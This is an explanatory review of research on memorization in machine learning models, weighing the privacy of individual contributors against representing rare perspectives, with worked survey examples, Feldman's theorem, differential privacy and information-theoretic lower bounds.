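# Does representing rare human perspectives in trained models require memorizing individuals?

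## What counts as representing a perspective, and what counts as memorizing a person?

Machine learning models, including the large language models behind chatbots, learn from examples that people produce, such as text, ratings and answers to questions. They mostly learn patterns that many examples share, but they also retain details of single examples, which researchers call memorization. This is a privacy problem when the example comes from a person. It may also be necessary for accuracy on rare cases, since a model can learn a pattern that appears in only one or two examples only by memorizing them. These two concerns conflict when a perspective is rare, meaning that only a few contributors (people whose text, ratings or answers are in the training data) express those values, judgments or experiences. People who want AI systems to reflect a range of human values want the model to include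 rare perspectives, while people who want to protect contributors want it to retain little about each of them. Whether one model can do both depends on what "represent" and "memorize" mean, and both words have several meanings.

To compare these meanings, suppose 50,000 people each describe their circumstances and then choose one of ten answers to a question about end-of-life care. A developer trains a model to predict the answer from the description. Of these people, k belong to a small community and all choose the same answer, which nothing in anyone else's record would lead a model to predict. What must the model store to predict that answer for a community member who was not in the data?

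The model needs the answer, which is one choice out of ten, or about 3.3 bits of information. It also needs a way to recognize a member of the community, and how much it must store for that depends heavily on k, the number of contributors from the community. Suppose each description contains 200 yes-or-no details, of which ten are common to the whole community and 190 are as random as coin flips. With k = 1, all 200 details are equally good candidates for what marks the community, so the model has to store much of the lone contributor's description, including the irrelevant parts. With k = 5, a random detail remains a candidate only if all five people match on it. The chance of that is one in sixteen, which leaves about twelve of the 190. With k = 50, practically none remain.

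This is a simplified version of a problem that Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) analyzed in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* In their account, a model must memorize when examples mix useful information about their subpopulation (a cluster of similar examples on which a model tends to make similar predictions) with irrelevant information, and the learning algorithm cannot distinguish the two.

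### Four things called memorization

**Label memorization** concerns only the answer. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) defines it as the chance that a model gets an example's label right after training with that example, minus the chance after training without it. If the other records leave all ten answers equally likely, a model that reliably gives the lone contributor's answer scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. For one of five members, the score is near zero if the other four are enough to teach the answer. A high score means that anyone who can give the model the contributor's description can learn her answer, but nothing else about her. *SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023) warns against equating this with overfitting. Overfitting is an average gap between performance on training data and on new data, so it does not identify particular examples, and memorizing a rare example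 can improve predictions on new ones.

**Excess memorization** concerns everything else in the record. It is how much the trained model reduces an observer's uncertainty about the training records, when the observer hasn't seen the training data but already has a perfect description of the population, including every community, its marks and its usual answer. Brown and colleagues write it as I(X; M | P), the mutual information between the dataset X and the model M, given the population P. In the example, it covers accidental details, such as the ward where the contributor's father died. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) proved for several simple classification problems that an accurate model needs less excess memorization as the number of examples from a cluster grows.

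These details may be the most intimate part of the record, but counting bits does not provide a way to extract them. Brown and colleagues say their bounds do not settle whether an attacker with realistic computing power could recover the data, although they did recover singletons (examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation) from small classifiers trained on synthetic data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates a related quantity, called unintended memorization, for real language models. It is the number of bits saved in encoding a text when the trained model is available, compared with using only a reference model that represents the general pattern. The estimate therefore depends on the choice of reference model.

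A model can memorize a contributor's label without retaining much else about her, and it can also retain personal details without memorizing the label. A memorized label can amount to just 3.3 bits. If a contributor gave the most popular answer, deleting her record would not change the model's prediction for her, but the model could still store her phone number.

**Extraction** means recovering training data from a model's outputs. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists several versions. The version that is strictest about the attacker's knowledge requires a prompt that someone could write without access to the training data. In a more permissive version, the attacker supplies the true opening of a training text and checks whether the model continues it word for word. Either would expose a contributor's own words, which is the harm most people think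 of when they hear that a model "memorized" somebody.

Output alone is weaker evidence of memorization than it looks. A model can add two numbers correctly without having seen the sum before, and it can finish the sentence "I want to die at home with my" because thousands of people end it the same way. When Morris and colleagues trained models on larger and larger sets of deduplicated web text, the share of training texts they could extract fell until it nearly matched the share for texts the model had never seen, at which point the remaining successes came from generalization.

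**Membership inference** means using a model to determine whether a given record was in its training data. The attacker typically has the record already and learns only that its author took part. That can be harmless, but if the 50,000 contributors were all hospice patients, knowing that someone took part reveals their prognosis.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests one of the strongest known attacks, which involves training many comparison models with and without each record. Under typical training conditions, the attack scored below 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the 1,000 records it flagged most confidently in one model, 713 were training data, but the researchers could extract none of them with meaningful probability. The easiest would have needed more than 230,000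 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success. Morris and colleagues report cases with a membership score of 0.97 and an extraction rate of zero.

Successful extraction does always imply membership, as Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. This fits with the warning from Morris and colleagues only if "extraction" means output that the model would have been very unlikely to produce without training on that text, which rules out a stock phrase about dying at home.

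### Differential privacy and the unit it protects

Differential privacy (DP) limits all of these traces together, by limiting how much any one unit of data can affect the result of training. Take a randomized training method A, two datasets S and S′ that differ in one unit, and any set E of possible trained models. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every such set,

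Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ E] + δ

Epsilon limits how much one unit of data can change the probability of any outcome. At ε = 0.1, the unit can make an outcome at most about 1.11 times as likely as it would otherwise be. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 5 it is 148, which is a weak guarantee. Delta allows for outcomes that exceed the limit, and it has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of contributors. Otherwise, with 50,000 contributors, a method that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/50,000.

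If the lone contributor's ten possible answers are equally likely beforehand, a bound that Feldman derives limits the chance that a differentially private model returns the right one to e^ε/10 + δ. At ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the limit is about 27 percent, compared with 10 percent for a blind guess.

The answer depends on what the privacy guarantee treats as one unit. Feldman's bound needs only the weakest choice, a single label. The two datasets being compared differ in one person's answer, so the guarantee does not cover her description or her participation. DP-SGD, the standard private training method, caps the influence of each example and adds random noise. In its plain form, its unit is one example, which for a language model is usually a stretch of text. The strongest choice is to treat everything that came from one person as the unit.

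Protecting each text can leave a person with far weaker protection, because epsilon adds up across that person's texts. Suppose a method protects each text at ε = 0.1, and one member of the community has written forty posts about her view. For all her posts together the guarantee is only ε = 4, so the factor e^ε rises from 1.11 to about 55, and delta gets worse too. The method also treats fifty posts by one person the same as one post each by fifty people. Its k is therefore a number of texts, and a model can learn one prolific writer's opinion as though a whole group held it.

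### Three ways to represent a view

Pluralistic alignment means building AI systems that can reflect a range of human values instead of one average. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) splits it into three aims. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of work up to October 2026, organizes the field around the same three.

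- **Overton pluralism**: the model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. A view is represented if it appears among them.
- **Steerable pluralism**: the model can answer from a perspective that the user specifies. A view is represented if the model, told to answer as a member of the community would, gives the answer that members actually give.
- **Distributional pluralism**: the model gives each answer as often as some reference population does. A view is represented if it comes up in proportion to its share.

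A tiny community fares quite differently under each. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree. Fifty people in 50,000 are not a significant swath, so their view would need suggestive evidence, and it is not obvious what would count as evidence on a question about how to die. Under distributional pluralism, the community's share is 0.1 percent at k = 50 and 0.002 percent at k = 1, so a model that never gave the community's answer would still come within a thousandth of a perfect match.

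That changes if the reference population is the community itself, where the target share is 100 percent according to the data. This is why Wu and Bodhwani insist that any claim of pluralism name the people whose judgments define success. In their hypothetical case, two groups are the same size, and 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences matches the overall population perfectly but gets both groups badly wrong. However, dividing people into finer groups leaves fewer respondents behind each estimate, until at k = 1 the "distribution" of the community's views is one person's answer.

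The three aims also require different information. To list a view among others, a model needs the view but not who holds it. In the survey example it hardly needs the data, because the ten answers are printed on the form, but in open-ended text a view that only one person has voiced must come from what she wrote. Matching the overall population requires almost no information about a group this small. Steerability requires the most, because the model has to connect a kind of person with an answer. At k = 1, label memorization measures exactly that connection.

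### When one person holds the view

With fifty contributors from a community (k = 50), a model can learn what the community thinks without depending on any one contributor's answer. Any one of them could withdraw and the model could still learn the community's view. Outsiders could then make a good guess about her view too, whether or not she took part, and differential privacy does not guarantee against that. At k = 5, the community's view is harder to separate from each contributor's answer, but it is still possible. At k = 1, the data contain nothing about the community's view except her answer, so a model that gives the community's answer is giving hers. The data also can't show whether the other members would agree with her.

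The formal definitions do not resolve this, and they conflict on whether anything private has happened. The answer scores close to the maximum on label memorization. If it really is the community's answer, it does not count as excess memorization, because a hypothetical observer who knows the population would already know it. Differential privacy with a small epsilon keeps the model from reliably reproducing the answer, whether we regard it as her secret or as her community's perspective.

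Whether she comes to harm then depends on who can link the view to her. A nurse who knows that only one member of the community filled in the survey can do it immediately. Strangers can now also get help from AI. Mireshghallah and Li's *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* describes models that infer a person's age or location from innocuous text, and research agents that assemble scattered public facts. In one of its examples, an agent found the name of somebody's cat in a comment in a web page's code. Removing the contributor's name from her record gives little protection, because when the data includes only one member of her community, the community's name identifies her almost as well.

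## Why can accuracy on rare groups depend on memorizing single examples?

When only one contributor comes from a community, a model can give the community's answer only by repeating that person's. One person in 50,000 barely affects average accuracy, but a dataset may contain thousands of people who are each the only one of their kind in it. Feldman proved that a model that ignores them all can be much less accurate than one that memorizes all their answers, even if some of those answers are flukes.

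### The theorem

Feldman treats the data as a mixture of N subpopulations, and all examples in a subpopulation share one correct label. The learning algorithm isn't given the frequency of each subpopulation, but it may be given the overall shape of the distribution, just as someone can know that a country has a few large religions and hundreds of tiny ones without knowing which are which. Feldman draws each subpopulation's frequency at random from a list of possible frequencies, then rescales the results to sum to one. A separate random process assigns the labels, so a subpopulation's label provides no information about its frequency.

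The learner then gets n examples, and some subpopulations turn up exactly once. For any learning algorithm A, Feldman proves that

expected error of A ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons that A gets wrong)

The error here is an average over all the problems that the random process could generate. The penalty for each singleton is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

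where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The formula has a simple meaning. A subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once among n examples with probability nα(1 − α)^(n−1). The denominator therefore weights each possible frequency by its chance of producing a singleton, and the extra α in the numerator turns the fraction into an average. So τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that have appeared exactly once. A model that mislabels a whole subpopulation makes errors at a rate equal to that subpopulation's frequency, which makes τ₁ the average cost of getting a singleton wrong.

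If the labels in the data are correct, the best algorithm repeats them for every subpopulation it has seen and makes its best guess for the others. Any algorithm that does otherwise makes extra errors. The full theorem has similar terms for subpopulations that appear twice, three times and so on, but in those cases the algorithm may be able to learn the label from the other examples.

So far the theorem only requires the model to fit the singletons, meaning to get their labels right. Memorization comes in when the model could not have done so otherwise. As a formula, the measure of label memorization is

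mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h trained on S without example i]

where S is the dataset, h is the trained model, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the description and label of example i. It follows that the chance of error after training with an example equals the chance of error without it, minus the memorization score. A model can therefore fit a label that the other data don't reveal only if its score is high.

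A low score is harder to interpret, because it can mean that the model would have predicted the label without training on the example or that it failed to learn the label even with that training. *Memorisation Cartography* (2023), a study of machine translation, separates these cases by plotting the two probabilities against each other.

### Why a model has to fit outliers too

Fitting a singleton improves accuracy only if other members of its subpopulation come up later. Feldman distinguishes "atypical" subpopulations, which have a frequency of around 1/n, from "outliers", which are so rare that they will almost never recur. In a survey with n = 50,000, drawn from a country of 50 million people, an atypical subpopulation would have about 1,000 members nationwide. If one of them took the survey, memorizing that person's answer helps the model predict the answers of the other 999. An outlier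 subpopulation may have only one member, in which case memorizing that person's answer doesn't improve accuracy on anyone else.

The learner can't tell an example from an atypical group apart from an outlier, because each appears in the data once. It can be accurate on the atypical groups only by memorizing the outliers as well.

Feldman illustrates this with an artificial population in which half of the people belong to subpopulations with frequency 1/n and the other half, the outliers, belong to subpopulations with frequency 1/n². About 27 percent of the singletons then come from the more common kind. A learner that knew the true frequencies could skip all the outliers and lose at most 1/n in accuracy. If the learner doesn't know the frequencies and gets only half of the training labels right, as it would by guessing at random between two labels, its error is more than 13 percentage points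 above the best achievable.

A more realistic case uses Zipf's distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17 percent of the examples are singletons. Each singleton the model gets wrong adds at least 0.47/n to its error. The rarest subpopulation has a frequency of only 0.09/n, about a fifth of that, so the typical singleton comes from a group worth learning about. With ten equally likely labels, a model that learns nothing from singletons still gets a tenth of them right by chance. Its extra error is 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, compared with a lowest possible error of about 15 percent.

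This result depends on having enough subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. If every subpopulation is either well represented or far rarer than 1/n, a model can ignore singletons with almost no loss of accuracy, even when the dataset is full of them. Very small communities can be this rare. A community of ten people in a country of 50 million has a frequency of one in five million, a hundredth of 1/n in the survey. If one of them is in the data, the theorem gives a reason to memorize her answer only because she might have come from a larger group.

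Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that research groups small classes, valid but unusual examples, and plain errors together. They argue that methods designed to suppress errors therefore also discard the unusual examples, which matter for fairness. In Feldman's setting, a learner cannot tell errors from unusual examples because its only clue is how often a subpopulation appears. Real records contain other clues. For example, three paragraphs about what a contributor's congregation teaches about dying are less likely to be a fluke than a single odd box ticked on a form. A learner that could use such clues could avoid memorizing some of the outliers.

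### Limits on memorization cost some groups more

Suppose a training method keeps every memorization score at or below 0.5. Feldman calculates what this costs in problems with ten labels and Zipf frequencies:

| Subpopulations | Examples | Lowest possible error | Extra error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.113 | 0.035 |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 0.107 | 0.031 |

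The first two rows can describe two groups in one dataset of 60,000 examples. Both groups contain the same number of subpopulations and are subject to the same limit, but the limit lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller one. The number of subpopulations also matters. In the last row, a group with 50,000 examples but five times as many subpopulations loses about twice as much accuracy as the group in the first row, so a large minority with a lot of internal variety can also lose more accuracy.

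Most of the smaller group's disadvantage here comes from having less data. Without the limit on memorization, its error is already 11.3 percent, against 1.8 percent for the larger group, and the limit widens that gap from 9.5 points to 11.5. The limit raises the larger group's error proportionally more, nearly doubling it, while the smaller group's error rises by about a third. Model compression and regularization (methods that discourage complex models) can limit memorization in this way, and Feldman shows that differential privacy does too.

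### Do human views meet the assumptions?

Feldman had image and text classification in mind, and the theorem may not apply to people's values, because opinions might violate at least three of its assumptions.

**The other data don't reveal the answer.** In Feldman's bound, limiting memorization adds the following to the expected error for each singleton:

τ₁ × c × (1 − p − γ)

Here p is the probability that the best guess from the rest of the data is correct, and γ is the highest memorization score the method permits. c is the margin by which the observed label is more likely to be correct than any other label. If the rest of the data leave ten answers equally likely, the observed label is certain to be correct, and γ = 0.5, the bound is 0.4 τ₁. If the best guess from the rest of the data is instead correct half the time, the bound drops to zero.

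Models may often be able to guess rare views in this way. The survey example assumed that nothing in other people's records would lead a model to the community's answer, but that answer might follow from attitudes to prayer, hospitals and family duty that thousands of other contributors share. The first part of the theorem would still hold, because getting the lone contributor wrong would still add τ₁ to the model's error. But the model could represent the view without having seen her answer, so fitting her answer would no longer imply memorizing it. The theorem would then no longer show that limiting memorization reduces accuracy, and the corresponding result about differential privacy would also fail.

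A model can avoid memorizing an answer only if it can find the pattern behind it. Feldman's argument also applies when a simple rule exists but the learning algorithm lacks the computing power to discover it. Whether a view requires memorization therefore depends partly on the model. A small model trained only on the survey might have to memorize an answer that a large language model could infer from its training text about the religion.

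Memorization can also make it harder for a model to find the pattern. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) shows that networks often learn a simple explanation that fits most of the data and memorize the exceptions. If the explanation rests on a misleading correlation, the network predicts poorly on new cases. Suppose a model learns that people from one region all give the same answer, then memorizes the members of a small religion who don't. Its training error is now zero, so training no longer pushes it to learn that religion explains the difference.

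Feldman's theorem assumes that everyone in a subpopulation has the same label, but members of a community often disagree. If 60 percent would refuse a treatment and 40 percent would accept it, two randomly chosen members give the same answer only 52 percent of the time. Feldman extends the theorem to noisy labels, where the factor c reduces the benefit of memorizing. But that extension treats the less common answer as an error, and here both answers are sincere. A model that fits the answer of a community's only contributor might present one side of a disagreement as the community's view.

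Feldman also notes that subpopulations need not match categories people would recognize, because they depend on which examples the learning algorithm treats as similar. A model might split one community across several subpopulations or merge it with a larger one.

Learning one member's answer changes the model's predictions for the others, an effect Feldman calls coupling. A coefficient λ₁ between 0 and 1 measures the strength of coupling for singletons, and the theorem's penalty becomes λ₁τ₁. If λ₁ is zero, the model can memorize the contributor perfectly without benefiting the rest of her community.

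Coupling is strong when members of a subpopulation resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. In that case, a rule that gives each new example the answer of its most similar training example has λ₁ = 1. Feldman also proves strong coupling for certain linear classifiers and argues that neural networks probably behave similarly.

In the survey, however, community members had only ten of 200 details in common. If the other 190 are coin flips, and all 200 are coin flips for outsiders, then two members agree on about 105 details on average, and a member and an outsider agree on about 100. But among 50,000 outsiders, the closest match to a given member will agree with her on around 130. A rule that copies the most similar contributor would therefore almost always copy an outsider. Storing the lone contributor's record would not help her community unless something else led the model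 to give more weight to the details that members share.

### Memorized parts can be reused

A rare perspective can be partly predictable and partly new. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) studies cases where a model learns a rare feature from one example and then uses it in combinations it has never seen.

Zhou and colleagues analyze a linear model, in which each label is the sum of the contributions of a few features, plus random noise. Common features appear often enough for the model to learn their contributions well. If an example contains just one rare feature, the model can in effect subtract the common features' contributions, leaving the rare feature's contribution plus the noise. The researchers prove that, for suitable frequency distributions, a model that fits its training data can predict labels for new combinations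 of t rare features, even if each appeared only once in training and no two appeared together. The expected squared error grows roughly as σ²t, where σ² is the variance of the noise.

In the survey, one contributor might be deaf and another might belong to the small religion. If the effects of deafness and religion add up, the model could predict the answer of a deaf member of that religion. But anything peculiar to the one religious contributor is noise, and it affects the prediction for everyone who shares her religion. The additive assumption is also doubtful for values, since belonging to both groups might lead to a view that neither suggests alone.

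Zhou and colleagues tested this idea by training small neural networks to add the values of three images. Most images were handwritten digits, but ten were unfamiliar characters that each appeared only once in training. Each test example contained two of those characters. A network that processed each image separately before combining the results had a test loss of 0.14 when it memorized the training data, and 0.64 when a strong penalty on large parameters prevented memorization. A network that mixed the three images from the first layer had a loss of about 23 in both cases, so memorization helped only when the architecture suited the task.

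The test reused the same ten character images, so the experiment shows that networks can recombine memorized items, but not that they can recognize new instances of them. Another experiment, with rare 9s, used new digits in the test, and networks that processed each image separately did well.

A rare view made entirely of common parts may therefore require no memorization. But if only one contributor supplies a part, memorizing it becomes more valuable, because the model can use it in every combination where it appears. Zhou and colleagues caution that their theory covers only linear models and their experiments only small networks, and that memorization can do harm when rare examples are mislabeled.

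### Tests on images and text

Researchers have tested the long-tail explanation on trained models, but not for values. The labels in these experiments are object names, question topics, the tone of film reviews and logical relations between sentences, and people mostly agree on which labels are right.

The main test comes from Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, each on a random 70 percent of the training images. Each image was therefore used to train about 1,400 models and left out of about 600. They compared these two groups to estimate how much the image affected predictions for itself and for every test image. Measuring memorization directly would require retraining a model many times without each example, which would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000.

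About 32 percent of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The memorized images therefore helped accuracy more than average, but not by a large margin. Among the high-scoring images, the researchers found a mixture of unusual examples and mislabeled or ambiguous ones, as the theory predicts.

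The theory also predicts that single memorized examples should matter for particular test cases. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images in which the model had memorized the training image (a score of at least 0.25) and including it in training raised the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 0.15. In ImageNet, they found 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, or just 2.9 percent of the test set. Of those test images, 1,298 depended this strongly on only one training image.

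They found a larger share, 8.9 percent, in CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories. They also removed all of its training images that were in high-influence pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000, and retrained the model. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 73.5 percent. Accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72 to 45 percent, which accounted for nearly all of the overall loss. This is the pattern the theorem describes, in which a few training examples greatly affect accuracy on a few cases and barely affect it on the rest.

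Some of the strongest effects are artifacts. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, although more than 80 percent of the pairs fell below that level. Similarly, if the same person's answers appeared in both the training and test sets of opinion data, a model could seem to have learned a community's view when it had only learned to recognize one member.

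More recently, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tried to suppress memorization during training. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, they gave each training image an extra, random label and trained a small add-on to predict it from the network's internal representation of the image. Random labels have no pattern, so the add-on can succeed only if the representation identifies individual images. On ImageNet, it eventually predicted about 70 percent of the labels. The researchers then penalized the network for representations that made these predictions possible.

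The penalty lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100 but raised it by 1.5 points on ImageNet, which seems to contradict Feldman's theory. When Becker and colleagues trained on smaller portions of ImageNet, the benefit disappeared, even though the networks memorized more. On a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes, networks under the penalty could no longer correctly predict the classes with few training images. A developer who looked only at average accuracy on a well-sampled dataset could miss the harm that suppressing memorization does to rare classes.

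The gain on ImageNet isn't clear evidence that less memorization is better, either. The penalty acted on the network's last layer, but memorization increased in several earlier layers. When the researchers suppressed memorization in every layer, accuracy did not improve.

In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) repeated the removal test on three language tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. In all three, removing the most memorized examples reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. On film reviews, removing the most memorized 30 percent lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30 percent.

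The most memorized reviews tended to express their verdict indirectly. About 36 percent of the phrases in the most memorized negative reviews were positive, compared with 23 percent in negative reviews generally. One of the most memorized praised a film's "tremendous promise" before calling it a pile of clichés. This is somewhat closer to the problem of rare perspectives, because the model had to learn that unusual wording can express a familiar judgment, though that judgment was still one of two common ones.

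Zheng and Jiang also estimated memorization with a mathematical approximation instead of retraining, and Li and colleagues warn that this approximation becomes less accurate in deep networks. The comparison with random removal doesn't require exact scores, but it can't show whether individual test sentences relied on single training examples.

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) provides some evidence of that kind for models that predict text instead of assigning labels. It compared models trained with and without particular texts, and found that training on one highly memorized text could drastically change predictions on other texts. The models and training sets were orders of magnitude smaller than those behind modern chatbots.

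## How much about each person must a model keep, and does it fall as more people share a view?

When only one member of a community contributes to the training data, a model must recognize the other members to give them her answer. To do so, it may have to keep most of her description, which can include hundreds of personal details. The amount it must keep falls as more members contribute, slowly in some problems and very fast in others.

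### One record per community

Brown and colleagues proved their result for lone contributors with a task called cluster labeling. Each record describes a person as a list of d yes-or-no features. Each community has its own small set of features on which all its members have the same values, and the members' other features are set by coin flips. The model trains on n records, each labeled with its community, and then must name the community of a new person.

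Their experiments used 500 communities, 500 records and 1,000 features, with about 170 fixed features per community. Two members of a community therefore agree on about 585 features, and two strangers on about 500. Chance moves these counts by only about 16, so a model that keeps a member's whole record can reliably match a new member to it. If the model keeps only 100 features of each record to save space, a new member matches about 58 of them and a stranger about 50, but chance moves these counts by about 5. Among several hundred records from other communities, a dozen or more will match the new person at least as well as the right one.

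If the fixed features could be identified, a model would need to keep only 20 of them, because a stranger would match all 20 only about once in a million times. But a single record doesn't show which features are fixed and which are random, so the learner has to keep a large share of them all.

Brown and colleagues prove that when there are about as many communities as records, any learning method with nearly the best achievable accuracy must produce a model that holds on the order of nd bits about its training records, where n is the number of records and d is the length of each record in bits. In the experiment, nd is 500,000 bits. The requirement comes from the singletons, the records that are the only ones from their community, which are about 184 of the 500.

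These bits are excess memorization, or conditional mutual information, which is how much the model reveals about the records to an observer who already knows every community's fixed features. If she also knows which community a record came from, she is uncertain only about its 830 other features, or 830 bits. A model that lets her reconstruct the record perfectly contains all 830 bits, and none of them help anyone recognize the community. The learner memorizes them because it doesn't know the community's fixed features in advance. If it did, it could ignore the records and have no excess memorization.

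For cluster labeling, the proof can't show that a model must hold more than about 72 percent of the information in the singletons, though the researchers conjecture that the true figure is close to 100. They prove the stronger result for a second task, a very simplified version of text prediction. Each community has a reference string of bits, contributors supply noisy opening stretches of it, and the model must predict the bit that follows a new stretch. The new stretch could stop anywhere, so the model might need any bit of a contributor's record. As accuracy approaches the best achievable, the model must hold nearly all the information in the singletons.

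### What an attacker could recover

Brown and colleagues also tried simple attacks on synthetic data, because a lower bound on information doesn't show that anyone could extract it in a reasonable time. They trained logistic regression models (simple linear classifiers) and small neural networks. The attacker could query a model and knew the community label of a singleton. One attack starts with a random record and goes through the features in turn, setting each to whichever value makes the model more confident in that label.

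This attack recovered essentially every bit of the singletons from the logistic regression models and 94 percent of the bits from the neural networks, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. A variant recovered almost 98 percent from the neural networks.

In one training run, a network memorized the singletons' records well before it could classify new members of their communities. After about 750 training updates, the attack recovered almost 90 percent of the singletons' bits, but the network still misclassified nearly all new members. A model can therefore perform badly on a small group and still retain a lot of information about it.

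These models were tiny, and real records are not lists of coin flips. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, asked when theory guarantees that an attack exists. In their basic attack, the attacker lists candidate records, runs a membership test on each, and keeps those that pass. Because the list is long, the test must be very reliable. Ignoring constants, with 50,000 training records and a 10 percent chance of even one false alarm, the attack would need 25 billion candidates and a false-positive rate of about four in a trillion.

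For one class of learning problems, stochastic convex optimization, they also give an efficient attack that recovers a constant fraction of the training records, even when there are far too many possible records to list. So a method that is accurate on every possible data distribution must be open to reconstruction on some of them. However, the attacker in these proofs designs the distribution and knows its parameters, which makes the result weak evidence about a survey of real people.

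### Why more contributors help

Feldman and colleagues studied the case where a community has several contributors. Below, n is the number of contributors from one community, and the model's task is to distinguish new members of that community from outsiders.

Their argument uses strong data processing inequalities. The ordinary data processing inequality is the rule that processing data can't add information. The strong version says how much information must disappear when the connection between two things is noisy. The argument has four steps:

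1. An accurate model must hold some information about members it has never seen. At an error rate of 10 percent, it needs a little over two bits about each new member.
2. It can get this information only from the contributors' records. Members resemble one another weakly, so at most a small fraction ρ of what the model holds about the records also applies to a new member. For every bit about the new member, the model must hold at least 1/ρ bits about the records.
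3. Some of those bits describe the community as a whole, which doesn't count as excess memorization. A second inequality caps their share at τ, which leaves at least (1 − τ)/ρ.
4. Several records together reveal more about a new member than one does. As n grows, ρ rises and the minimum falls.

How fast the minimum falls depends on what members have in common. In a **Gaussian cluster**, each record is a list of d numbers, made up of a weak common profile plus individual variation that follows a bell curve. Feldman and colleagues make the profile just strong enough for one record to be enough to recognize other members. For a single record, ρ is then about 1/d. Averaging n records cancels some of the individual variation and raises ρ about n-fold, so the minimum is of order d/n.

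A simple algorithm matches this lower bound, apart from a logarithmic factor, for n up to the order of √d, or about 32 people when d is 1,000. It averages the records, keeps about d/n of the features, rounds them, and compares new people with the result. The lower bound still holds for larger groups, but the researchers know of no algorithm that matches it there.

In a version with yes-or-no features, the minimum also falls as d/n up to about √d contributors. Once n passes roughly √d log d (above 200 people in this example), the minimum drops almost to zero. A majority vote on each feature then reveals the community's profile, which the model can store while keeping almost nothing specific to the contributors.

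In a **sparse cluster**, the kind in Brown and colleagues' task, members match exactly on a few fixed features and are random on the rest. Each new contributor halves the number of random features on which everyone agrees by chance, which roughly doubles the share of fixed features among those everyone has in common. The number of features needed to tell members from outsiders is proportional to one over the square of that share, so it falls to about a quarter. With n contributors and d features, the minimum the model must keep is of order d/2^(2n), and an algorithm that stores only features on which all contributors agree matches it up to a logarithmic factor. The result holds for n up to a small multiple of log d, or a handful of people. Brown and colleagues point out that after about log d records, the learner can identify the fixed features exactly.

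Both algorithms compress what they learn. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities* (2026) discusses related results in which compressing a model removes memorization that had looked unavoidable, and concludes that much depends on the definition of memorization and the form of the model. In these cluster problems, though, the bounds also cover compressed models, so compression can't go below the minimum without losing accuracy.

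### Bits per person

The table shows the minimums for d = 1,000, without constants and logarithms.

| Contributors | Gaussian, total bits | Gaussian, average per person | Sparse, total bits | Sparse, average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 250 |
| 2 | 500 | 250 | 63 | 31 |
| 4 | 250 | 63 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | outside the range | outside the range |

Only the shape of the decline is meaningful. The full sparse bound subtracts a term of order √d log d. When d is 1,000, that term is about as large as the first term, 250, so the theorem gives no guarantee at this size. With a million features, the first term is about 250,000, while the subtracted term is only in the tens of thousands. The gap between 1,000 and 250 in the first row is also an artifact of the dropped constants.

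The theorems give totals for the whole group, not amounts per person. Morris and colleagues prove that for independent records, the amounts a model holds about each record add up to no more than the amount it holds about all of them together. For an algorithm that meets the Gaussian bound, the average per person is therefore at most about d/n². With ten contributors, that is 10 bits each on average, a hundredth of what the model holds about a lone contributor. But the model may hold more about one of the ten than about the others, and ordinary training may keep far more than the minimum about all of them.

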